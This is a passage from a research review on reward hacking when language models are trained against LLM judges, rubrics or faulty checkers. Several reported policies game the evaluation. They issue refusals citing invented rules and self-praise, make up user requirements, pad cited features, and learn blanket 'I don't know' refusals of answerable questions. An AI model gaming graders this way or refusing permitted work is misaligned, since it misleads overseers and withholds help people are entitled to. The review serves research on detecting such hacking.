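When a task has no answer key, researchers usually check a policy's progress with a stronger judge that takes no part in training. Liu and colleagues used one for general instructions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI used a panel of three for questions in medicine and science. In both studies, policies earned grades in training that the stronger judges did not confirm, but Liu and colleagues also found that a policy could fool the stronger judge.

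### Judges that copy the gold standard

Liu and colleagues trained their judges to reproduce the grades of gpt-oss-120b, the gold standard, so that a policy's reward and its final test would measure the same thing. The direct-grading judges learned only to output a grade. The reasoning judges, which write out their reasoning before they grade, first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. They were then trained with reinforcement learning, using a reward of $1-(\hat s-s)^2/81$, where $\hat s$ is the judge's grade and $s$ is the gold grade, so a grade three points off received 0.89. The main effect of this second stage was to reduce malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%.

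After this training, the direct-grading and reasoning judges agreed about equally well with the gold standard on the 738 test answers, but using them as rewards produced very different results. Policies hacked direct-grading judges of every size, although larger judges delayed the fall in gold scores and allowed a higher peak, much as larger reward models did in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Gold scores kept rising with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters. With a reasoning judge of 1.7 billion parameters, they peaked higher than with the direct-grading judge of that size, then declined.

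The longest runs produced 1.2 million or 9.8 million graded answers, depending on whether the batch size counts answers or instructions. That works out to about 1.3 or 10.5 passes through the 117,000 training instructions.

The table lists eight of the judges by their agreement with the gold standard. "Ordinary hacking" means the gold score fell while the training judge's grades rose.

| Judge | Agreement | Result as a training reward |
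|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct grading, with rubrics | 89.7 | Ordinary hacking |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Gold score rises to a high level |
| 14B, direct grading | 87.8 | Ordinary hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | Better than low effort, worse than full effort |
| 8B, reasoning, without the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Ordinary hacking |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Gold score rises to a high level |
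| 4B, reasoning, without the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Ordinary hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | More severe hacking than at medium effort |

The policies hacked the judge with the highest agreement with the gold standard, even though it received a rubric for each instruction, written by gpt-oss-120b. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's agreement was almost four points lower, yet its policies' gold scores rose. Differences of a few points, which might well decide a developer's choice of judge, therefore did not predict how training turned out here. Agreement may still help tell a good judge from a terrible one; the comparison doesn't rule that out, because seven of the eight judges fall between 85 and 90.

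The reasoning judges at low, medium and full effort wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens before grading. Training against judges that reasoned longer gave better gold scores. But the low-effort judge also agreed less with the gold standard and learned from 125,000 examples instead of about 165,000, so reasoning length may not explain the whole difference.

Access to the gold judge's reasoning made a clearer difference. Two of the judges in the table learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without imitating gpt-oss-120b. One of them had nearly the same agreement as the successful 4-billion-parameter judge, but the policies trained against it hacked it in the ordinary way. Liu and colleagues conclude that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning can be critical.

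Another explanation is that imitation gave the judges the gold standard's weaknesses along with its skills. A policy trained against a close copy of gpt-oss-120b would then learn to write answers that gpt-oss-120b also overrates, whereas the tricks learned from a less faithful copy would not work on it. Both explanations predict the gold scores in the table, so telling them apart requires reading the answers.

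### How the policies earned high gold scores

Liu and colleagues read about 100 outputs of the Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. All were refusals of the kind described earlier, which cited an invented rule and praised the refusal. The policy made the praise look separate from its answer. In one example, the user asked for a short essay on good habits. The gold-standard judge treated the invented rule as real, noted that the answer contained nothing adversarial, and gave it a 9.

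Early policies had tried to manipulate their judges, so the researchers had already included instructions in the judge's prompt to look for adversarial content and rate such answers as very poor. After they found the refusals, they changed the prompt's format, wording and structure and added rules against this particular pattern, but the gold-standard judge still failed to detect it.

Gold scores began to rise steeply only after 700 to 1,000 steps, or at least 700,000 graded answers, whereas hacking in Wang's runs began after a few thousand. A 500-step run would have ended before this rise, and its slowly climbing gold score would have looked like modest, healthy progress. Some of that progress may have been real, but the gold score can't be used to confirm that.

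The exploit also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, even though that benchmark uses different instructions and its judge, GPT-4.1, compares two answers instead of grading one. The table gives style-corrected scores, with the baseline model at 50.

| Model | Creative writing (250 prompts) | Hard prompts (500 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
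| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the 4B reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |

GPT-4.1 therefore ranked the refusing policy above its own creative writing. The refusals were much less effective on the hard prompts, which include software and mathematics problems. Policies trained from two small Qwen models did not reach the same level, so training against a reasoning judge doesn't always produce an exploit this strong.

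The second row is from a separate experiment where the judge compared pairs of answers. Each instruction had eight answers, and each answer's reward was the share of the other seven that it beat. Training took about six times as long as with single grades, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. A direct-grading pairwise judge picked the same winner as the gold standard 90.0% of the time, and the policy trained on it showed ordinary reward hacking. A reasoning judge picked the same winner 94.8% of the time, and the policy trained on it again scored high with the gold standard.

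This policy did attempt the tasks, but it also made up user requirements that its own answer met. In a published example, GPT-4.1 treated these as part of the user's request and marked down the competing answer for ignoring them. Without the style correction, the policy scored 99.2 on creative writing and 97.2 on hard prompts, the highest scores on both lists. It also scored high with the training judge and the gold standard, as well as on an independent benchmark, and the researchers discovered the problem by reading its answers.

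### Rubric rewards in medicine and science

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric. They trained on each set once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with gpt-oss-120b, the model that Liu and colleagues used as a gold standard. The judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of points earned. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers against the same rubrics, so any difference between the judge's reward and the panel's came from how they applied the criteria.

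To follow hacking over time, the researchers looked only at credit that a policy had just gained. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks it as met at one checkpoint but did not at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is

$$\frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}.$$

Suppose an answer gains credit for criteria with weights 3, 2, 2 and 1, and the whole panel rejects the last two. The rate is (2 + 1)/8, or 37.5%. A criterion doesn't count as exploited if even one panel judge accepts it, which makes the measure conservative.

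| Field | Training judge | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 39% → 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 63% → 75% |
| Medicine | gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The first measurements cover only the first 25 steps. The medical runs used every question five times with 16 answers each time, or about a million graded answers in 475 steps. So within the first 25 steps, or roughly 50,000 answers, 39% of the new credit from GPT-4o-mini went to criteria that the whole panel rejected.

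That first reading may be little worse than the judge's credits were before training. On the untrained model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%, measured against the panel's majority. If the majority accepted 30% of the criteria, GPT-4o-mini credited 33.5%, and about 31% of its credits were wrong. (The 30% is an assumption; the untrained model earned 25% of the rubric points under a stricter rule that required the panel to be unanimous.) The same calculation for gpt-oss-120b gives 15%, the bottom of its range during training. By this rough estimate, the strong judge's new credits during training were almost as reliable as its credits in an evaluation, while the weak judge's became much less reliable.

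The exploitation rate can also rise when real improvement slows, even if hacking doesn't increase. Suppose the judge newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria, 60 correctly and 40 wrongly. If new correct credits later fall to 20 while new wrong credits stay at 40, the rate rises from 40% to 67%.

The panel's scores don't have this weakness. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the policy's panel score rose from 24.6% to a peak of 37.9%, then fell to 36.0% by step 450. In science, it rose from 30.2% to 35.7%, then fell to 35.3%. The training judge's scores climbed throughout. The panel scores look more like a plateau than the steep declines under Wang's weakest judges.

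Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, after about 420,000 graded answers, then fell to 27.7 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. (The paper gives a quarter, but the loss works out to 19% from its scores.) The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b reached 31.9 at step 350 and was still at 31.6 at step 450. GPT-4.1 applied the rubrics, so this test also depended on an LLM judge, but it didn't depend on the rubrics used in training.

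A larger policy did not make the weak judge fail noticeably sooner or more severely. In repeats of the medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the larger models earned higher scores from the panel. Each configuration had only one training run, so small differences between sizes would be hard to detect.

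Across the four main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and sorted them into three types:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the judge gave credit for only some of them.
- In 35%, the judge treated something unstated as stated. For example, it might credit an answer for explaining a recommendation when the answer only made the recommendation.
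- In 29%, the judge accepted a related idea, or merely the right topic, in place of the specific claim that the criterion required.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many such errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. So these policies earned more credit through the kinds of error the judges had been making all along, rather than settling on one trick as the refusing policy had. The classification of errors relied on language models, including GPT-5.4, which was also on the panel.

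### A stopping signal without a judge

Checking every criterion with three expensive models costs a lot, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that uses only the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then compute how probable the policy finds those same answers with and without the rubric in view:

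$$\Delta=\text{average }\big[\ln\pi(y\mid x)-\ln\pi(y\mid x,\text{rubric})\big]\text{ per token}.$$

If the average log-probability per token is −1.0 with the rubric and −1.4 without it, Δ is −0.4. Δ moves toward zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write if it could see it. The answers written with the rubric are a reasonable target, because the untrained medical model scored 75% with the panel when it could see the rubric. No version of the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini scored above 38% without seeing it.

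Within each run, Δ followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. In all four main runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Δ stalled or reversed partway through, but there was no sign of a problem in the training reward.

Stopping on time gained little, though. Across the three policy sizes in the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, stopping at the peak of Δ lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the peak of the training reward. The signal would be more valuable in a run where quality collapses, but its reliability there is unknown.

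The signal also depends on the rubric being sound. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, Δ improved until the end of training, and the rubric scores more or less did too. But when the panel compared the trained medical policy with the untrained model without seeing the rubric, it preferred the untrained model.

### The same panel with and without a rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues ran this comparison on 500 medical questions. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b on 85.8% of the questions, but without the rubrics it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The panel also rated both models on a scale from 1 to 7.

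| Quality | Untrained model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain the difference. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Less than 9% went to criteria that rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. During training, the policy's score on the first kind rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the second fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims. A judge that applied such rubrics perfectly would still reward padding. The researchers present this as a correlation, since they didn't train on rubrics with a different balance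 of criteria.

By one panel member's ratings, training with the stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, instead of GPT-4o-mini still reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even in science, the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b won only 37.6% of the comparisons against its starting point.

The verdict without rubrics is not neutral either. The judges were instructed to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This is sensible for medicine, but it favors the untrained model's shorter answers. On HealthBench questions, where training lengthened the answers less, the judges preferred the untrained model much less strongly. It won about 57% of the comparisons that had a clear winner, and its overall rating was only 0.24 points higher.

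A similar experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* supports the more pessimistic verdict. A policy's score on physicians' criteria fell by half while its score on the training rubrics rose. The panel's three models gave opposite verdicts on the same two policies depending on what they were prompted to look for, which is also a problem for using judges as a gold standard.

### When the gold standard shares the judge's errors

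A panel seems safer than a single judge because an answer has to fool several models at once. How much safer depends on how often their errors coincide. If k judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Gupta and Joshi's example of nine judges worth about two votes appears to come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which measured a correlation of 0.39. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item in total. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.5. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. With correlations in the range of these two papers, a panel of three would be worth roughly 1.7 to 2.4 independent judges.

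Those correlations come from answers that had not been optimized against a judge. Training can push answers toward errors that several judges share. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a Qwen3-4B model judged its own answers to GSM8K problems and then trained on its verdicts. The share of its answers that it passed rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. Judges not used in the training also accepted more of its wrong answers after training.

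| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% → 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 44% → 55% |

Even a panel that required judges from three model families to agree accepted more than half of the wrong answers after training. The setting was unusually favorable to hacking, because a restrictive answer format suppressed the policy's reasoning and kept its accuracy low. When the policy could reason, its accuracy was 76% to 88%, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy after training was only about 9 to 12 points.

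Wang tested whether wrong answers that had fooled his Qwen judges would also fool a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge, and found that this depended on which Qwen judge was used in training. On his fooled-fraction scale, 0 means no increase over the judge's original error rate. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge scored 0.05 and −0.18 for the two policies, while those that had fooled the two stronger Qwen judges scored between 0.07 and 0.36. However, the automatic check had misread some correct answers from the strongest judge's runs as wrong.

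A possible reason is that a weak judge accepts many errors that other judges catch, while the errors that get past a stronger judge convince most models. Liu and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Exploits of the direct-grading judges failed on gpt-oss-120b, whereas exploits of the better reasoning judges worked on both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. The Qwen3-4B result is a partial counterexample, because that judge was weak from the start and its errors still carried over.

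If the pattern holds, a stronger judge works well for detecting that a policy has hacked a weak judge, but is less reliable for checking a policy trained on a judge nearly as strong as itself. A gold score that falls while the reward rises is then fairly good evidence of hacking, but if both rise, the policy may have improved or may have learned to exploit errors that both judges share.

This ambiguity affects the most encouraging result in the medical and science runs, which is that gpt-oss-120b agreed closely with the panel throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with human experts on about 3,200 criterion-level labels in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally and has a maximum of 100. The three panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, gpt-oss-120b scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and GPT-4o-mini scored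 76.3 and 74.5.

By this measure, the panel was no closer to the experts than the strong training judge was. When the panel rejected a criterion that gpt-oss-120b had credited, the experts might have agreed with either, so the exploitation rates of 15% to 28% could include mistakes by the panel. The rates would also miss any error that the panel shared with gpt-oss-120b. The experts had graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which were not trained on these judges' grades. To test how far the panel can be trusted here, experts would have to grade answers from the trained policies, including on criteria where all the judges agree.

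## Which judge errors a trained model picks up

A judge's error rate doesn't show which of its errors a policy will learn from. To find out, several groups have added known errors to a judge or checker, or traced a judge's own errors one by one, and then looked for their effects in the trained model.

### Errors about single answers

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 training runs on short factual questions. The policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, had to answer from memory or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" always earned 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward only if the grader would accept the answer more than half the time. Each run used GRPO with a KL penalty and 30,720 graded answers, enough for about five passes through 750 training questions. Yue and Vance then tested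 the policy on about 750 new questions. The graders included the answer key, a much stronger model, and five judges of 8 to 13 billion parameters. Each of these five judges output a probability that the answer was correct and accepted the answer if that probability passed a threshold.

All the judges accepted some wrong answers. On training questions, the judge used to train a policy accepted that policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. The policies had mostly memorized wrong answers that their judges accepted for individual training questions.

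A grader whose errors were designed to have no pattern gave the same result. It followed the answer key but also accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a hash function, which turns text into an arbitrary number. After the policies were trained, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of their wrong answers to training questions, but only 35% to 36% of their wrong answers to new questions, which is the rate expected by chance. Memorization also depended on seeing the same question again. The first repeat visit raised the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 12 points, while 100 extra training steps with the same number of visits raised it by at most 3 points.

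This seems to conflict with Wang's experiments on school mathematics, in which judges also accepted more of the policies' wrong answers to held-out problems. Answer length may explain the difference. Wang's policies wrote full solutions, and a fluent style can fool a judge on any problem. Yue and Vance asked for a few words and allowed at most 32 tokens, which left little room for style. When they built a grader that accepted most long wrong answers, the policies gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. In one run without a KL penalty, a small Granite model answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, because its judge accepted that sentence.

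### Twelve verdicts about former states

At the default threshold of 0.5, the Qwen judge accepted so many wrong answers that its policies learned to answer nearly everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the judges' thresholds. At the strictest setting, each judge accepted only about 35% of the untrained policy's answers. The Qwen judge's threshold there was 98%, so it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, which it rated 96% likely to be correct.

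Seventeen of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered twelve correctly, and the strict Qwen judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama said "I don't know" when asked for 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had known before, none of which had appeared in training. It did so for only 1% of the 65 present-day capitals in the same test.

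GRPO can turn a single verdict into a large positive or negative advantage. Suppose seven of eight rollouts say "Rome" and one says "I don't know". The refusal's advantage is −2.65 if the judge accepts "Rome" and +2.65 if the judge rejects it. The eleven questions accounted for only about 450 of the run's graded answers, similar to the few hundred rewarded mistakes that preceded hacking in Wang's runs.

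To show that these verdicts caused the refusals, the researchers removed the judge from training. They copied another strict judge's rejections onto the training questions, then set the verdicts on the twelve former-state answers by hand, changing nothing else. The table gives the share of known former-state capitals that each policy refused, averaged over two runs.

| Former-state answers rejected in training | Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
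|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 of 12 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |

The refusals in the first row come from the grader's strictness about everything else. The effect was even clearer with a more lenient grader that accepted about as many answers as the answer key would. Llama refused 5% of the questions about capitals when this grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them all.

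Which answers were rejected mattered as well as how many. When the researchers spread the same number of rejections arbitrarily across the training questions, Llama refused 95% of questions about capitals of former states and 60% of those about capitals of present-day states. When they rejected answers to whole kinds of question but none about capitals, the policies refused at most 2% of questions about former-state capitals. A policy thus seems to single out a category for refusal when the grader rejects answers in that category and accepts similar answers outside it.

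The policies also distinguished between former and present-day states more sharply than their judges did. A strict OLMo judge would have rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The policy trained with that judge refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states.

Training changed whether the models answered, but left most of their knowledge of the capitals intact. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know" while the trained Llama model wrote its answer, it gave the correct capital for 94% of the questions it had refused under the Qwen judge. Across four strict judges, the figure was 95% for Llama and 90% for the Qwen policy.

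This failure came from false negatives, so a policy can fail without exploiting any false positives. Egashira and colleagues' policy could avoid its checker's false negatives by answering in Chinese. In Yue and Vance's experiment, the policy could earn more by not answering. The harm from a false negative therefore depends on how else the policy can earn a reward.

### How accuracy, abstention rates and a jury missed the loss

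Questions about former states are rare in an ordinary test set. Among the 750 held-out questions from PopQA, the dataset used for these runs, Llama knew only 11 capitals of former states. Refusing to answer all 11 would lose half a point on each, which would lower the overall score by about 0.7 on a scale where 100 means every answer is right.

The loss didn't show up in the abstention rate either, because strict judges changed which questions the policies refused without increasing the total. At the same overall abstention rate, policies trained with strict judges refused, per 100 new questions, 25.5 whose answers they knew, and policies trained with random rejections refused 26.6.

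A developer could therefore cause the loss with a setting that looks sensible. When the Qwen judge's threshold was set so that it accepted as many answers as the answer key would, Llama scored 81 out of 100, against 82 at the lenient default. Its wrong answers fell from 18 to 6 per 100 questions. But it refused an average of 42% of the questions about former-state capitals, ranging from 10% to 68% over five runs.

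Using several judges didn't help at the strictest setting. Yue and Vance combined five judges into a jury that accepted an answer if at least three of them did. The jury distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than any single judge, with an AUC of 0.96 on the Qwen policy's answers, compared with 0.90 to 0.94. But the judges often rejected the same correct answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. The jury rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former-state answers, and the policies trained on its verdicts refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of questions about former states' capitals.

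This comparison held the jury to the same strictness as the single judges. Because a jury is more accurate, a developer could use a looser threshold without accepting more wrong answers. The researchers calculated that a looser jury would have rejected only two to four of the twelve answers, but they didn't train a policy with it.

### A checker with known faults

Unlike an answer naming a capital, an explanation can be partly right. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) used a task in which a program can score explanations exactly. The model being trained, Qwen3-4B, explains why a security gate allowed or blocked an AI agent's action, such as sending an email. The gate applies a list of rules to ten features of the request, including the user's role and the destination. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can find every minimal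 sufficient reason, which is a set of features that settles the decision but would no longer do so if any feature were dropped.

The exact checker first identifies the features that an explanation cites. Precision P is the share of these that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason. Recall R is the largest share of any one such reason that the explanation covers. The score is

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

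minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. One explanation from late in training cited eight features, only three of which mattered. Its precision was 0.375, so even with a recall of 1 it scored only 0.55.

The researchers damaged this checker in seven ways and trained a policy on each version for 150 steps, with eight explanations per step. The exact checker also scored every rollout, but its scores didn't affect training. They also measured each checker's selection error, which is how often it prefers the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half. They measured the selection errors below after these runs had finished, so the runs don't test whether selection error can predict damage in advance. In the table, "generous" means the checker scores explanations too high on average, and two final scores mean two runs. The policy started at 0.731, and training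 with the exact checker brought it to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in the other.

| Damage to the checker | Average bias | Selection error | Final score from exact checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks only whether the cited features settle the decision | Generous | 21% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Measures recall but not precision | Generous | 19% | 0.692 |
| Checks only the stated decision | Generous | 45% | 0.714 |
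| Confuses related features | Slightly generous | 4% | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Lacks one of the gate's rules | Strict | 7% | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Uses an LLM to identify cited features | Strict | 9% | 0.865 |
| Random noise, 5% per feature | Strict | 8% | 0.821 |
| Random noise, 15% per feature | Strict | 19% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random noise, 30% per feature | Strict | 35% | 0.641 |

The policies exploited the first two checkers by padding. Neither checker penalizes irrelevant features, so the policies cited more features, up to an average of 8.6 of the ten in one run. The explanations became slightly shorter, so a developer who tracked only length would have missed the padding. The decision-only checker instead gave nearly every explanation full marks, which left 137 of the 150 steps with no advantage to learn from.

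Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that generous errors do more damage than strict ones, 2.3 times as much in these runs. That figure depends on a correction for the share of steps that changed the policy. Without the correction, the two padding checkers and the checker with 15% noise had about the same selection error and did about the same damage. The padding checkers did that damage with only 50% to 66% as many steps that changed the policy.

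Runs with a second training program support the conclusion better. In those runs, the checker that asked only whether the cited features settle the decision lowered the final score by about 0.08 relative to the exact checker, while 15% noise lowered it by 0.02 and 30% noise by 0.07. The same checker lowered the score in all ten replication runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, much smaller than the original 0.218, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

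Generosity alone is not enough to cause hacking. The checker that confused related features was slightly generous but did little harm, because it rarely gave the worse explanation a higher grade. The LLM-based checker also did no measurable harm, but it was used in only one run, and the LLM only listed the features that an explanation cited, while a program calculated the grade.

The padded model also padded its citations on real access policies, where even the exact score didn't show the problem. Its F₁ of 0.779 was the highest of six models because citing nearly everything works fairly well on those policies. The padding was visible in its recall of 0.965 and precision of 0.702.

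### Biases planted in a rubric judge

CHERRL, a test environment for rubric-based training, makes a judge's bias visible by adding it to the reward separately. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used one LLM judge to grade each answer and another to check it for a chosen feature. (This is not the Wang who compared twelve pairs of policy and judge.) The policy, Qwen3-4B, received the first judge's grade, plus 0.5 if the second judge found the feature. They planted preferences for four features, one at a time, in training on general instructions and on medical questions.

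The policy exploited six of the eight combinations. The onset in the table is the step at which the bonus had clearly separated the reward from the ordinary grade and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. The odds ratio, calculated from the first 60 steps, is the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one.

| Task | Planted preference | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
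|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Phrases of blessing | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | A set format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Phrases of blessing | Not exploited | – |
| Medical | A set format | Not exploited | – |

The policy took longest to exploit self-praise, which at first appeared mostly in worse answers, whose lower ordinary grades offset some of the bonus. Egashira and colleagues found a similar pattern: their three-token triggers did little damage if they were uncommon and tended to come with wrong answers. CHERRL has only six cases, so it can't separate this effect from the effect of how common a feature was at the start. It suggests that the policy may have missed the last two biases because the features were rare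 in those tasks.

Most of the biases spread quickly after the onset. The format spread more slowly, probably because Qwen3-4B had trouble producing it. When asked directly for the format, the model got it right 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A larger bonus led to an earlier onset but didn't make the format spread faster.

Of the planted biases, the preference for self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage. The policy trained with it scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias.

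Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that uses the training logs to find when hacking began. It could read the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not the separate bonus. It detected all six cases, and its estimate of the onset was within 16 steps for five of them. For the format, which spread gradually, the estimate was 82 steps late. Monitors that read answers one at a time missed three of the six cases, probably because a blessing or a favored word looks harmless in a single answer. All six runs in this comparison contained hacking, and each had a single planted bias with a large bonus, so detection could be harder in an ordinary run with several weaker biases.

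### Random errors and learnable errors

Yue and Vance compare many kinds of error by dividing each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions. A value of 0 means none of the effect carried over, and 1 means all of it did.

| Grader's error | Share carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepts arbitrary wrong answers, chosen by a hash | 0.01 |
| Rejects correct answers to a random half of each kind of question | 0.04 |
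| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
| Rejects correct answers because the judge is strict | 0.17–0.27 |
| Accepts wrong answers that all the judges accept | 0.26 |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejects most correct answers to certain kinds of question | 0.77–0.87 |

False positives and false negatives appear at both the low and the high end of the table. The researchers directly tested whether wrong rejections carry over more than wrong acceptances, and found no support for it. It matters more whether the policy can predict when the error will occur, from the question or from the form of its own answer. If it can, it can learn a rule and apply it to new questions. If the error is arbitrary but stays the same for a given question, the policy can only memorize it. If the error varies randomly each time, there is nothing specific to learn.

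Much of the work on noisy checkers fits this distinction. According to Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of training questions, and a Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. By contrast, when Egashira and colleagues used an arithmetic checker that accepted any answer containing "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. Zhao and colleagues trained a policy against a judge that tended to accept phrases that open a line of reasoning, and 94% of its outputs became just "Thought Process:".

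In a case similar to the memorized answers, Zhang trained a policy on program tests that passed some wrong programs. These errors raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on new problems barely changed.

However, random errors sometimes do more than slow learning. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, a Llama model collapsed with only 30% of questions reversed. In El Mansouri's experiments, random reversals caused losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. In the security-gate experiment, a 15% error rate on each of ten features, which alters about 80% of explanations, left the policy below its starting score. With an earlier version of the training program, which didn't limit the size of updates, the score collapsed to 0.083 under the same noise. One run with that program also had a poor result with the exact checker, so part of the problem was unstable training.

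The option to abstain creates another exception. If a grader rejects 38% of correct answers at random and accepts no wrong ones, an answer must be at least 81% likely to be correct (0.5/0.62) to score as much on average as "I don't know". Yue and Vance saw this kind of effect with an actual answer key, which rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers because it listed too few acceptable wordings. These errors were spread over all kinds of question. After training, Llama abstained on 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen runs answered "I don't know" to everything. The policy couldn't predict which correct answers the key would reject, but it could learn that abstaining usually had the higher expected reward.

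Neither random false positives nor random false negatives are consistently more damaging across studies. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiments, false positives did somewhat more damage when the gap between the true positive rate and the false positive rate was the same. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found false negatives more damaging on school mathematics, as Arunkumar and colleagues note.

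### One accuracy figure for two uses

The hand-edited verdicts show that a small change in a grader's accuracy can greatly change what a model learns. Two lenient graders differed on only twelve of 750 questions (1.6%), but Llama refused 5% of former-state capitals when trained with one and 90% when trained with the other. If a developer used these graders to evaluate models on the same questions, each model's two scores would differ by at most 1.6 points, and models more than a few points apart would keep their order. Twelve errors scattered over unrelated questions would lower accuracy by the same amount, but there would be no single category for the model to learn to refuse.

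A judge's average score on a test set depends much more on how many errors it makes than on what those errors have in common. In training, however, a shared property allows a few errors to affect thousands of new answers. The selection error in the security-gate experiment has a similar limitation, although it measures ranking instead of accuracy. Selection error was 21% for a checker that taught padding and 19% for one with random noise. The final scores were also similar, but only the first checker produced a consistent habit.

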